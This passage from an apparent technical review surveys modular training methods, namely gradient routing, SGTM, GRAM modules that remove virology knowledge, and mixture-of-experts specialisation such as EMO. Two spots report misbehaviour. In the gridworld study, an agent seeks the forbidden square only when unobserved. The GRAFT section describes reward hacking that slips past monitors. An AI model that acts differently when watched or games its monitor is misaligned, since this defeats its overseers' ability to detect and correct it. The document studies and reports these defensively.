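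Training with rewards alone worked badly here. The agent received +1 for reaching either square and −1 if the researchers could see that the square was GHOST. It learned to avoid GHOST under oversight and to go to a nearby GHOST otherwise, which is the behaviour those rewards encouraged.

For the routed version, they built a network with a DIAMOND expert, a GHOST expert and a gate that mixed their outputs. When they could see which square the agent had reached, they updated only the matching expert and trained the gate to choose it. When they couldn't, they updated the network as usual. After training, they steered the agent with the DIAMOND expert. With 5% of squares under oversight, the agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods did with 30%.

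This is a disposition component in the opening section's terms. The researchers let the tendency to seek GHOST develop in a known place and then removed it, so the agent had no reason to learn to hide it. But the setting is very simple, and Cloud and colleagues point out that the method works only if the remaining expert acts sensibly without the other, which won't be true in general.

### Coping with wrong labels

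*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a new version of the mask, called selective gradient masking (SGTM). The 2024 version usually blocked gradients at the activations of a few layers. This also changed the gradients of earlier weights that passed through those activations, and it still let some shared weights learn from the text that the researchers wanted to confine. On that text, SGTM computes all the gradients normally, then sets those of the shared weights to zero just before the update. It reserves a few neurons and an attention head in every layer as the module.

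| Training text | Module in the forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to confine | on | module only |
| Labelled as something else | off | shared weights only |
| Unlabelled | on | both |

If the developer turns the module off for some general text during training, the shared weights learn to work without it. The developer can then remove the module later without the damage seen in the 0.7-billion-parameter model.

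The researchers first confined Spanish to one module of a model with 64 million parameters, trained on stories in English and Spanish. To imitate a poor classifier, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. With the module removed, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million *leakage*, here about 0.7%. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

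Shilov and colleagues also measured which weights unlabelled text would change. Spanish text mostly changed the module's weights and English text mostly changed the shared weights, as the absorption explanation predicts. But Spanish is easy to separate, since many of its words never occur in English. The method also reduced performance in English. The final model was about as good at English as a model trained on 99% filtered data was after 80% of its training.

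Biology is more like the subjects that developers worry about. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia, labelled by Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, the SGTM model had the least knowledge of biology. Its knowledge of the neighbouring subjects fell between that of the two filtered models. The likely reason is that many medical articles contain some biology. The weak filter leaves this biology in and the strict filter removes the medicine too, whereas SGTM can keep the medicine and absorb part of the biology.

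This carried a training compute penalty of about 5 or 6%. The model was also slow to relearn biology, needing 350 further training steps to match an ordinary model. The strictly filtered model needed just as many, while a model that had lost its biology through RMU, a standard unlearning method, needed 50. The SGTM model may have resisted retraining partly because it was slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model that did equally poorly on general text, the two were relearning biology at about the same pace by the end.

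### One core and several modules

The removable virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp modules in the opening section come from an extension of this work, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026. Each MLP block in the network becomes a large *core* MLP plus one small auxiliary MLP per subject, and the block adds up their outputs:

*h*ₒᵤₜ = *m*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*_N*E*_N(*h*).

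Here *h* is the block's input, *E*₁ is the core and the other *E*s are the auxiliary modules. Each *m* is a switch, either 0 or 1, and *m*₁ is always 1. If *E*₂ is the virology module and the only auxiliary module switched on, the block outputs *E*₁(*h*) + *E*₂(*h*). Setting *m*₂ to 0 removes the virology module. The rest of the transformer, including attention, is shared.

During training, the label on each batch of text sets the switches:

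- On a virology batch, the core and the virology module both take part in the prediction. The module always learns from the result, while the core and the other shared weights learn from it only with probability *p*_as.
- On a general batch, the core makes the prediction, usually alone. With probability *p*_cr, the program also switches on one auxiliary module at random. Every part that is switched on learns.

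For their main run, Roland and colleagues set *p*_as to 0.5 and *p*_cr to 0.2. Of 100 virology batches, all would train the virology module and about 50 would also train the core. Of 100 general batches, about 20 would include a module, or roughly five for each of the four modules.

Letting the core learn from virology data has both benefits and drawbacks, as does exposing the virology module to cooking data. The researchers needed a way to measure them.

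### Converting loss into compute

Roland and colleagues use the compute ratio from the previous section, but they calculate it separately for each subject, because a rise in loss of 0.2 can be trivial in one subject and serious in another. They train a baseline model on all the data and record its loss on each subject throughout the run. Another model's compute ratio on a subject is then

(baseline step at which the loss equals the other model's final loss) ÷ (baseline's final step).

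Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. If another model finishes with the virology loss that the baseline had at step 5,000, that model's compute ratio on virology is 0.5. A model that matches the baseline's final loss has a ratio of 1.

To read off the steps, the researchers fit a curve to the baseline's losses, *L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^−α, where *s* is the step and the other letters are constants. The curve keeps falling as *s* increases, so a model that beats the baseline can score above 1. The score is sensitive to small changes in loss. If α is 0.1, *s*₀ is 0 and the baseline finishes at a loss of 3.00, its loss at step 5,000 was about 3.22, so a 7% increase in loss halves the score.

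A model never scores 0 on a removed subject, even with perfect filtering. Much of what helps it predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which it learns from other text. The fair target for removing a subject is therefore the score of a model trained on data with that subject filtered out.

### What the three settings trade

The third setting, the auxiliary factor *p*_af, controls how often training draws on a specialist subject. At a value of 1, the subject appears in training as often as it does in the data. The main run used 4 for Lisp and 3 for the other three subjects. With a higher value, the model learns a rare subject more thoroughly, but because total compute is fixed, each extra batch of virology, for example, replaces general text.

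Roland and colleagues measured the other two on small models trained on children's stories. Raising *auxiliary spread*, *p*_as, improves quality but weakens separation. When they raised it from 0 to 1, the compute ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose modules were on, and from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories, because the core was learning from more text. But the score on removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89, so the core had learned much of what the modules were meant to hold.

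Raising *core robustness*, *p*_cr, trades specialisation for stability. At *p*_cr = 0, the modules never train on general text, and switching one on cuts the score on general stories from 0.98 to 0.87. Values between 0.4 and 0.8 give about 0.93 with or without a module. At 1, the core always trains with a module present and comes to depend on it, so the score with every module off drops to 0.79. The modules' scores on their own topics also fall from 1.05 to 0.92 as *p*_cr rises from 0 to 1.

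### Results on children's stories

The stories came from a synthetic collection of two million, each on one of 48 topics. The researchers gave four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, their own modules and treated the rest as general text. The model had 26 million parameters. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, four with just one of those four topics included and one with none of them.

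The table also includes LoRA and MaxEnt. LoRA here means small add-ons to a model already trained on filtered data. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that pushes a finished model towards random guesses on the unwanted topics. The last column gives the score after an attempt to retrain the model on a removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Topics left on | Topics removed | Removed, then retrained |
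|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM is within 0.02 of filtering in every column and uses one training run instead of five. Switching a module off also visibly changes the stories the model writes. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring sound outside. With the alien module on, the model wrote that he met a small glowing alien in the yard. When the module was off, it wrote that he looked out and saw tiny robots working in the fields.

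Roland and colleagues then increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 but kept the special topics at a fifth of the training text. The score on general stories stayed at about 0.88, and topics with their modules on stayed at around 0.9. Topics whose modules were removed scored between 0.65 and 0.74, rising somewhat as the number of modules grew. The researchers expected this rise because each module had less text to learn from.

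### Results on specialist subjects

The main experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers. Each of the four specialist subjects had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general data included papers from other fields in the same format as the specialist papers. Without them, a virology module could have scored well just by learning what a scientific paper looks like.

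GRAM again scored close to filtering on general text, on the subjects left on and on the subjects removed. Virology scored about 0.98 with its module on. Ablation raised loss mainly on specialist words. In a sentence about a dormant herpes virus, the model got worse at predicting words like "latency" and "viral" but hardly changed on the grammar around them. Multiplying a module's output by a number between 0 and 1 turned the module partly on. The score on its subject rose smoothly with that number, while the score on general text stayed flat.

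A low score after ablation could mean that the knowledge is still in the model but hidden. To check, the researchers continued training each reduced model on a small, fixed sample from the removed subject and recorded its best score on other text from that subject. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did. The MaxEnt model recovered most of its lost performance, so MaxEnt had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. This seems to be a common fault of methods that start from a finished model. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge. However, the retraining test assumes an attacker with limited data. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or compute could partly restore the subject even in a filtered model.

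### Larger models

The researchers repeated the experiment at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data along with model size and keeping only virology on. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, scores on the removed subjects fell under both methods, and retraining recovered less of the lost performance.

They suggest that a small model's progress on any specialist subject is mostly progress in general English, which it can learn from other text. A larger model already knows the English, so more of its further progress comes from facts that appear only in specialist text. This is encouraging, but the scores are relative to a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, larger models are still better than smaller ones at the subjects they were meant to lose. A developer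 who cares whether a model can help someone make a weapon needs to know its absolute performance, which can't be read from a compute ratio.

The two largest sizes had only one run each, and the 5-billion-parameter model did better on virology than the trend predicted. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in the training program. A single update usually combines gradients from several small batches. At the smaller sizes, the program made the same routing decision for all the batches in an update, and the researchers had raised *p*_af to compensate for the poor learning this caused. At 5 billion parameters, the program routed each batch separately, but the researchers hadn't lowered *p*_af again. In a check at 200 million parameters, separate routing raised the score on subjects left on from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the score on removed ones. The effect is large enough that anyone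 reproducing the method would need to get this detail right.

### Adding the modules afterwards

In the main experiment, LoRA did as well as GRAM. The LoRA version adds components at the end, so this result is relevant to whether developers need to design them in from the start.

LoRA trains a correction to a weight matrix *W*, called an *adapter*. The adapter is the product of two thin matrices *B* and *A*, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and trained one adapter for each subject on a mixture of that subject and general text. The adapters had as many parameters as GRAM's modules, and the total training compute was the same. Removing an adapter restores the filtered model exactly. GRAM offers a weaker guarantee because its core learns from some of the specialist text.

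The two methods scored similarly at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. To test whether the component's shape mattered, the researchers also swapped the designs in a model with 100 million parameters, training GRAM with adapters and adding small MLPs to a finished model. The scores depended on the training procedure and hardly at all on the shape. So the module apparently doesn't have to be there from the start of training when the goal is to remove one subject at a time and the labels are accurate.

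The conditions did favour LoRA, because each adapter had to learn only a small amount of text in a single pass. Roland and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that adapters struggle when there is much more to learn. They also found two situations in which GRAM did better.

With all four components switched on, GRAM's virology score was the same as with the virology module alone, although the model had never trained with all four on. With LoRA, adding the four corrections together made every score worse. Each adapter had learned to correct the frozen model by itself, so its training hadn't prepared it for the other three corrections. GRAM's modules never trained together on specialist text either, and the researchers say they have no clear explanation for why the modules combine better than the adapters.

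Four modules that can each be switched on or off allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so one training run could in principle replace 16 runs on filtered data. Roland and colleagues report on six combinations: no modules on, each module alone, and all four. The other ten, with two or three modules on, probably work too, but somebody would have to test them before relying on them.

### When half the labels are missing

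The second difference appeared when the researchers trained models with 400 million parameters after discarding half the labels. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general, so they trained the shared weights on half of the virology text. GRAM kept every module on for unlabelled text and trained all of them on it. It also needed smaller modules than before to work well.

With the modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the specialist subjects, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its score on general text was slightly lower, 0.96 against 0.99. Absorption would explain the result. Once labelled papers have made the virology module good at virology, it also makes most of the useful predictions on unlabelled virology papers, so most of the learning from them happens there.

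This is the best evidence for putting modules in early, and it partly answers the objection that the approach depends on accurate labels, which are scarce. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, and using it as a filter would discard over 8% of the training data. A developer using GRAM could label only the documents the classifier is sure about and rely on absorption for the rest.

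However, the researchers removed labels at random, so the labelled half was a fair sample of the unlabelled half. A real classifier misses particular kinds of document, such as a dangerous method described in unusual terms or in a paper about something else. If no labelled text resembles those documents, the module may lack useful features for absorbing them. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind among their open questions. A developer also has to choose the subjects before training begins, so a danger that nobody thought of will have no module.

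### Knowledge the model can work out again

After the virology module is removed, a model that is still strong in the rest of biology might work out the missing knowledge from general principles, or learn it from papers that a user pastes into the prompt. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of GRAM by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues raised this question, and asked what use the method would be once models keep learning after release.

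The reply there concedes that the problem applies to GRAM as much as to filtering, and addresses the case where a user supplies the material. A company that runs the model on its own computers can monitor what users paste in and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. Feeding in millions of tokens of virology also costs far more than asking a model already trained on the subject. Shilov and colleagues likewise expect SGTM to be vulnerable to dangerous information in the prompt, as filtered models are, and present it as one layer of defence among several.

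This is a fair defence of the method as an obstacle for attackers, but it is incomplete. The monitoring argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, which people can run unmonitored on their own machines. It also doesn't address a model that learns permanently from what it reads, since that model needs to read the virology only once. And if the model can work out the answer from ordinary biology, there may be no suspicious text to detect. How much this matters depends on how much of a dangerous skill lies in specialist facts rather than general ability, which next-token loss on virology papers doesn't measure.

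### What is inside a module

GRAM gives a component a known location, a job that can be stated as a subject, and a useful test with the module on and off. But the researchers tested the module only with the core it was trained with. They didn't move a virology module from one training run to another, and there is little reason to expect that this would work, since the module was trained on the signals of one particular core. They have shown that a module can be removed cleanly, but not that it can be replaced with a different one.

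The module is also as opaque as any other MLP. GRAM controls which text trains which weights but, as Roland and colleagues say, places no constraints on the representations that develop there. Nobody can tell by looking at the virology module which neuron stores information about influenza, or whether the module has learned a habit, like the pirate slang in the opening section, as well as facts. This is a problem for a developer who wants to check that the module is safe to leave on, but not for one who only wants to switch virology off.

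The method can target habits directly if the labels describe behaviour, as they did in the gridworld. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in training by cheating at the task. Penalising the cheating that an automated monitor catches can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The paper's method, GRAFT, instead confines the updates from detected cheating to an adapter and removes the adapter after training. In the paper's experiments, this could also prevent cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. This again looks like absorption. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

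### Use in real products

Anthropic collaborated on GRAM with AE Studio, a software and research company. When the results came out, GRAM had not been used in any Anthropic production model, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company is "not sure it ever will be". Using it in production would take significant engineering work, and the researchers evaluated it only on text prediction. Anthropic also acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

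Later attention has centred on open-weight models, because a developer could delete the dangerous modules before publishing the rest. In an August press release, AE Studio (2026) reported that Amodei had cited the research in July as one of several promising ways to make such models safer. In the same release, AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, claimed that the deleted knowledge stayed out even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. The experiments support this for attackers with a small sample of text, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it with as much text and compute as they can obtain, and nobody can recall the copy.

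## Components that form without labels during training

Gradient routing requires someone to choose the subjects before training and label at least some of the documents. A mixture of experts (MoE) requires neither, because the network learns during training which experts to use on each token. Many of the largest language models are MoEs, but the experts in an ordinary MoE mostly lack the distinct jobs that would make it modular. A change to the training rule brings the experts much closer to having distinct jobs.

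### How a mixture of experts works

An MoE replaces the MLP block in a transformer layer with a set of smaller MLPs, the *experts*, and a *router* that chooses between them. The router is usually a single matrix. For each token, it turns the activations into one score per expert, and the scores become probabilities that add up to 1. The *k* experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its probability:

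output = Σ *p*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*), summed over the *k* chosen experts.

In OLMoE, the open model examined in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026), each layer has 64 experts and 8 of them run on each token. Some models add a *shared expert*, which runs on every token. Developers use MoEs mainly because they let a model store far more in its weights without using more computation per token.

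Without some correction, a router tends to send nearly everything to a few experts. An expert that starts out slightly better receives more tokens, learns more from them and gets better still, while the others learn little. Developers therefore add a *load-balancing loss*:

*L*_LB = *n* × (*f*₁*P*₁ + *f*₂*P*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*P*ₙ),

where *n* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the share of tokens that expert *i* receives and *P*ᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. Suppose there are four experts and one runs on each token. If they share the work equally, every *f* and *P* is ¼ and the loss is 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1. If expert 1 gets everything, the loss is 4. This pressure keeps all the experts busy, but it has no term for what they are busy with.

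### What ordinary experts specialise in

When Mistral released its MoE Mixtral, its researchers checked whether particular experts specialized in particular kinds of text. They found little sign of this and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic. *RouterInterp* (2026) ran a similar check on about 10 million tokens from 16 collections of scientific papers, legal documents, code and web pages. Most experts received tokens from a given collection no more often than those tokens occurred overall, although some experts specialized strongly.

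Mixtral may be an extreme case. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, note that several other models use markedly different experts for different domains. They suspect that Mixtral's experts are so alike because its developers made them by copying a network they had already trained. But they argue that using different experts for different domains doesn't mean an expert has a job that people can understand.

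Their argument starts from the router being a matrix. If *P* is that matrix and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the activations for two tokens, then

‖*Ph*₁ − *Ph*₂‖ ≤ ‖*P*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖,

where ‖*P*‖ is the most that *P* can stretch any vector. Tokens with similar activations must therefore get similar scores, and usually the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version of this bound and confirm the pattern in five models. The reverse doesn't hold, because two tokens may differ only in ways the router ignores. To explain what an expert is for, one would first have to explain how the model arranges its activations, which nobody can yet do in general.

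Context also matters more in later layers. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight MoE from OpenAI, the word "apple" used many of the same experts in the first layer whether the text was about daily life or code, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Experts for a type of word should therefore appear mainly in early layers.

Two of their experiments show that intuition can fail badly here. In the first, they took 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems and looked at which experts in three MoEs processed them. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same share as one model's solutions to two different problems.

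The second experiment shows how testing components separately can mislead. When gpt-oss-20b read a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon, it used almost the same experts in the later layers for both. The researchers then used a single paragraph to choose 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, and removed the other 20. The loss on prompts rose by less than 10% across four topics, so the removed experts looked unnecessary. But removing them did much more damage when the text included the model's answers.

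Removing experts (ablation) gives more direct evidence about what they do. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested Command A+, an open-weight Cohere model with 218 billion parameters and 128 routed experts per layer. For each of six kinds of text (Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general knowledge), they chose 16 experts that the router especially favoured, and they fixed the lists before ablating anything. For a group to count as a module, removing it had to hurt performance more than removing 16 random experts, and hurt it at most a third as much on any other kind of text as on its own.

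Only the Arabic group passed clearly. Removing it raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80, above the threshold of 0.64 set by random experts, and raised the loss on any other language by at most 0.43. Removing the Spanish group raised the loss by 1.29 on Spanish and by almost exactly a third of that, 0.43, on Arabic, so small changes to the test changed whether the group passed. Removing the mathematics group lowered scores by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and 11 on a general exam, but these tests had only 25 and 80 questions.

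Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, while mathematics and code use the same reasoning components as other tasks. Their method may understate the separation. They seem to have removed the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, but expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next. Groups chosen separately for each layer might separate more cleanly.

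If one expert handles prepositions and another handles articles, the model needs both to process text on any subject. A developer who wants only the model's mathematical ability therefore can't keep a few experts and delete the rest. To make that possible, the experts used for mathematical text would have to learn to work as a group.

### One pool of experts per document

FlexOlmo and Branch-Train-MiX form such groups by assigning experts to domains in advance. This requires domain labels and fixes the domains before anyone knows how people will use the model. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), instead uses the boundaries between documents, which training data already contains. Because most documents stay on roughly one subject, *EMO* makes all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts.

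During training, each MoE layer does this in four steps:

1. The router computes its usual probabilities for every token in the document.
2. It averages them over the document. The *d* experts with the highest averages form the pool.
3. For each token, it sets the probabilities of all experts outside the pool to 0 and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
4. Each token uses its top *k* experts from the pool.

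Take a document of two tokens, with four experts, a pool of two and one active expert per token:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second token | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Document average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| First token, rescaled | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Second token, rescaled | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

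The pool is experts 1 and 2. The first token still uses expert 1. In an ordinary MoE the second token would use and train expert 3, but expert 3 is outside the pool, so the token uses and trains expert 2 instead, with a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If expert 3 specialized in prepositions, experts 1 and 2 have to learn to handle prepositions themselves, at least in documents like this one.

During training, the average covers the whole document, so an early token's pool of experts depends partly on later words. Those words don't exist yet when the model is writing new text. In use, someone either chooses a fixed subset of experts beforehand or leaves them all available.

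When Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a model with the pool fixed at 32 of its 128 experts, the model became specialized to that pool size. It scored 36.6% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 32 experts available, but only 33.6% with all 128. They therefore draw the pool size *d* at random for each document, between the number of experts active on one token and all 128. Training with random pool sizes raised the scores to 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128.

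### Why load balancing had to be global

Load balancing can work against the pool. Training divides each batch among many processors, and each processor normally computes the load-balancing loss on its own few documents. Suppose a model has four experts, and one processor has a single document whose pool is experts 1 and 2. If those two experts share the tokens equally and get all the probability, *f* and *P* are both (½, ½, 0, 0), and the loss is 4 × (¼ + ¼) = 2. The loss would fall to 1 if the document used all four experts equally, so it pushes the router to spread the document's tokens across all four, while the pool restricts them to two.

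EMO instead combines the token counts from all the processors. If other documents use experts 3 and 4 just as often, every *f* is ¼. The loss on this document is then 4 × ¼ × (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃ + *P*₄) = 1, no matter how narrowly the router concentrates its probabilities. Different documents can use different experts as long as the experts are used equally overall. Training was unstable with local balancing and much steadier with global balancing.

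The theory in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* agrees with this. In a simplified model, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove that load balancing makes the router ignore whatever all the tokens in a batch have in common, which could be the topic if the batch is small. They suggest this may explain an earlier finding that experts lose their topic preferences when developers balance the load over small batches.

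### What EMO keeps and what it loses

Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO and an ordinary MoE with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens, followed by a further 50 billion at a falling learning rate. Each has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active on any token, and 128 experts per layer, including one shared expert. With all the experts available, their scores in per cent were:

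| Test | Ordinary MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests, average | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers, average | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The paper describes EMO as matching the ordinary MoE, which is fair as a rough summary, but EMO is slightly worse on four of the five rows. In a shorter pair of runs on 130 billion tokens, it was also worse on the same four and better on MMLU. Any one of these gaps is small enough to be chance, but the repeated pattern suggests that the pools slightly reduce general ability.

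To extract a subset of experts for a subject, the researchers run a few example questions through the model, rank the experts in each layer by average router probability, and delete all but the highest-ranked. A single example was enough if it included some worked questions and answers. Across the subjects in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, keeping 25% of the experts lowered EMO's score by about 1 percentage point and the ordinary MoE's by about 10. Keeping 12.5% lowered them by about 3 and 15 points, respectively.

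The models' answers to one word problem show the difference. Tom gets four car washes a month at $15 each, and the model has to work out what he pays in a year. With all its experts, the ordinary MoE gives the right answer, $720. With 32 experts it answers 60, and with 8 it produces a string of meaningless numbers. EMO still answers $720 with 32 experts. With 8 it gives the wrong answer, 60, but in coherent sentences.

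The ordinary MoE's performance still fell sharply as the subset shrank when Wang, Bhagia and Min used Easy-EP, a better but more compute-intensive way of deciding which experts to keep. With EMO, both selection methods worked about equally well. In the shorter runs, EMO's 32-expert subsets matched or beat an MoE trained from scratch with only 32 experts.

These averages leave out the "other" category in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which contains questions that fit nowhere else. EMO's subsets did worse there than small models trained from scratch. The researchers excluded the category because it isn't a specific domain, and they take the poor result as further evidence that EMO's abilities are localised. That seems reasonable, but the exclusion means the 1-point and 3-point losses apply only to tasks that someone can identify in advance as belonging to one subject.

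To find out how each model's experts had divided the work, the researchers sorted the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their router probabilities. In the ordinary MoE, the clusters had descriptions such as "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles", and a single document's tokens were scattered across many of them. EMO's clusters included health and wellness, US politics and elections, news reporting, and reviews of films, music and books, and most tokens from one document fell into the same cluster.

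EMO's training forces tokens in the same document to use the same experts, which partly explains that last result. The grouping of separate documents on the same subject is more informative, because nothing in the training marked them as related. An AI coding tool wrote the cluster descriptions, so they are a rough guide at best. But the researchers also compared expert use across 24 human-defined domains, and EMO separated unrelated domains much better than the ordinary MoE did. The separation was clearest in the later layers.

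### Adding the pools at the end

Another test asks whether the pools have to be there from the start. Wang, Bhagia and Min took an ordinary MoE after its trillion tokens and introduced the document pools only for the final 50 billion, the last 5% or so of training. The table gives its MMLU scores beside those of EMO:

| Experts kept | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pools throughout training | 42.8 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 39.9 | 36.1 |
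| Pools only at the end | 42.3 | 41.3 | 38.8 | 35.4 | 32.1 |

Introducing pools early in training helps. With 16 experts, the model with late pools loses 6.9 points from its full score, while EMO loses 2.9. An ordinary MoE loses about 15 points on average at that size, so a short period of training with pools seems to provide more than half of the benefit. On GSM8K, the late version scored slightly higher than EMO at some sizes, including with all the experts.

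This weakens the case for designing components in from the beginning, as did the success of adapters in the previous section. But the late version still took a lot of training, 50 billion tokens with the whole model, and this was a single comparison at one model size.

### Other pressures that separate a network

EMO was not the first attempt to get usable groups of experts from unlabelled text. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens, and divided the attention blocks into modules as well as the MLPs. They replaced the usual balancing loss with one that rewards *mutual information* between tokens and modules:

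*L*_MI = −*H*(*m*) + average *H*(*m* | *x*).

*H* is entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread. The first term favours equal use of the modules across the batch, and the second favours concentrating the probability for each token *x* on one module. With two modules and two tokens, probabilities of (½, ½) for both tokens give a loss of 0. If one token gets (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the loss falls to −log 2, or about −0.69.

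This loss rewards any confident, even division. Sending all the nouns to one module and everything else to another could score as well as separating mathematics from cookery, and nothing keeps the tokens of one document in the same module. During fine-tuning, Shen and colleagues add a second loss that concentrates a task on fewer modules, and they report that they could then remove the unused ones without losing performance. However, they compared their models only with dense ones, which have no experts. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce the method, their version did no better than an ordinary MoE and got much worse when they kept less than 40% of the experts. Wang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but they say the original paper's figures show the same decline.

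*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) applies almost the same pair of pressures to small image classifiers, without a router. The main experiment divides a layer of 512 neurons into four modules. For each image, the module with the strongest response stays on and the others go to zero. The network classified 57.8% of images correctly, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The active module also became a better indicator of the image's class, as the mutual information between the two rose from 0.04 to 0.65, out of a maximum of about 1.39 for four modules.

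In another version, the same pressures applied during training but all the modules stayed on. The modules developed preferences for particular classes, but they worked poorly when only the strongest one was left on at test time, because each had learned to rely on the others. A module can therefore have a recognisable specialty and still work poorly alone, unless it had to work alone during training. EMO's pools similarly require groups of experts to work without the other experts during training.

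The ablation results are less impressive than the mutual information suggests. In the second of three fully connected layers, removing a module lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points on the classes that used it most and by 11 on the others, a gap of 11.0. An ordinary network, divided into modules that had played no part in its training, had a gap of 10.6. The method did better in the third layer, where its gap was 18 points and the ordinary network's was 7. The mutual information shows that module selection varies with class, but in the second layer it is a poor guide to how much more those classes depend on the modules they use most.

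Noise can cause a network to split into modules that nobody designed. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units to compute four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output. Ordinary training mixed the four inputs in the early layers and unmixed them later, which gives the same answers as the four separate channels an engineer would build.

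The researchers then added random noise to each unit's activation *h* during training, with a variance proportional to |*h*|^α. When α was 0, which gave every unit the same noise variance, the network stayed mixed. When α was 1 or 2, it separated into four channels.

The two pieces in the parameter decomposition section that added 5 and −5 to a score help explain why. Without noise, they cancel exactly. If each has noise with a standard deviation of 10% of its size, the errors don't cancel, and together they shift the score by about 0.7. Training can remove that error by shrinking both contributions to zero. If the noise is 0.1 regardless of size, shrinking them doesn't reduce the error. Mixing in irrelevant inputs and then cancelling them therefore increases the error only when larger activations are noisier.

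Qian and colleagues found a penalty that has the same effect without randomness. For each connection, it multiplies the square of the weight by the square of the activation passing through. The ordinary penalty on squared weights alone didn't separate the network into modules. Stronger noise produced clearer modules but less accurate answers, and the amount of data needed grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. If one function needs ten examples, each further function multiplies the requirement by at least ten. That is a serious obstacle for language, which presumably involves far more than four functions and may not divide into independent ones.

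### When nobody chooses the jobs

EMO's main advantage over GRAM is that developers don't have to predict which subjects will matter. After training, they can write a few questions on a new subject and use them to find the experts that handle it. Unlike a GRAM module, the resulting subset of experts is a working language model, so developers can test it by itself on exam questions with known answers.

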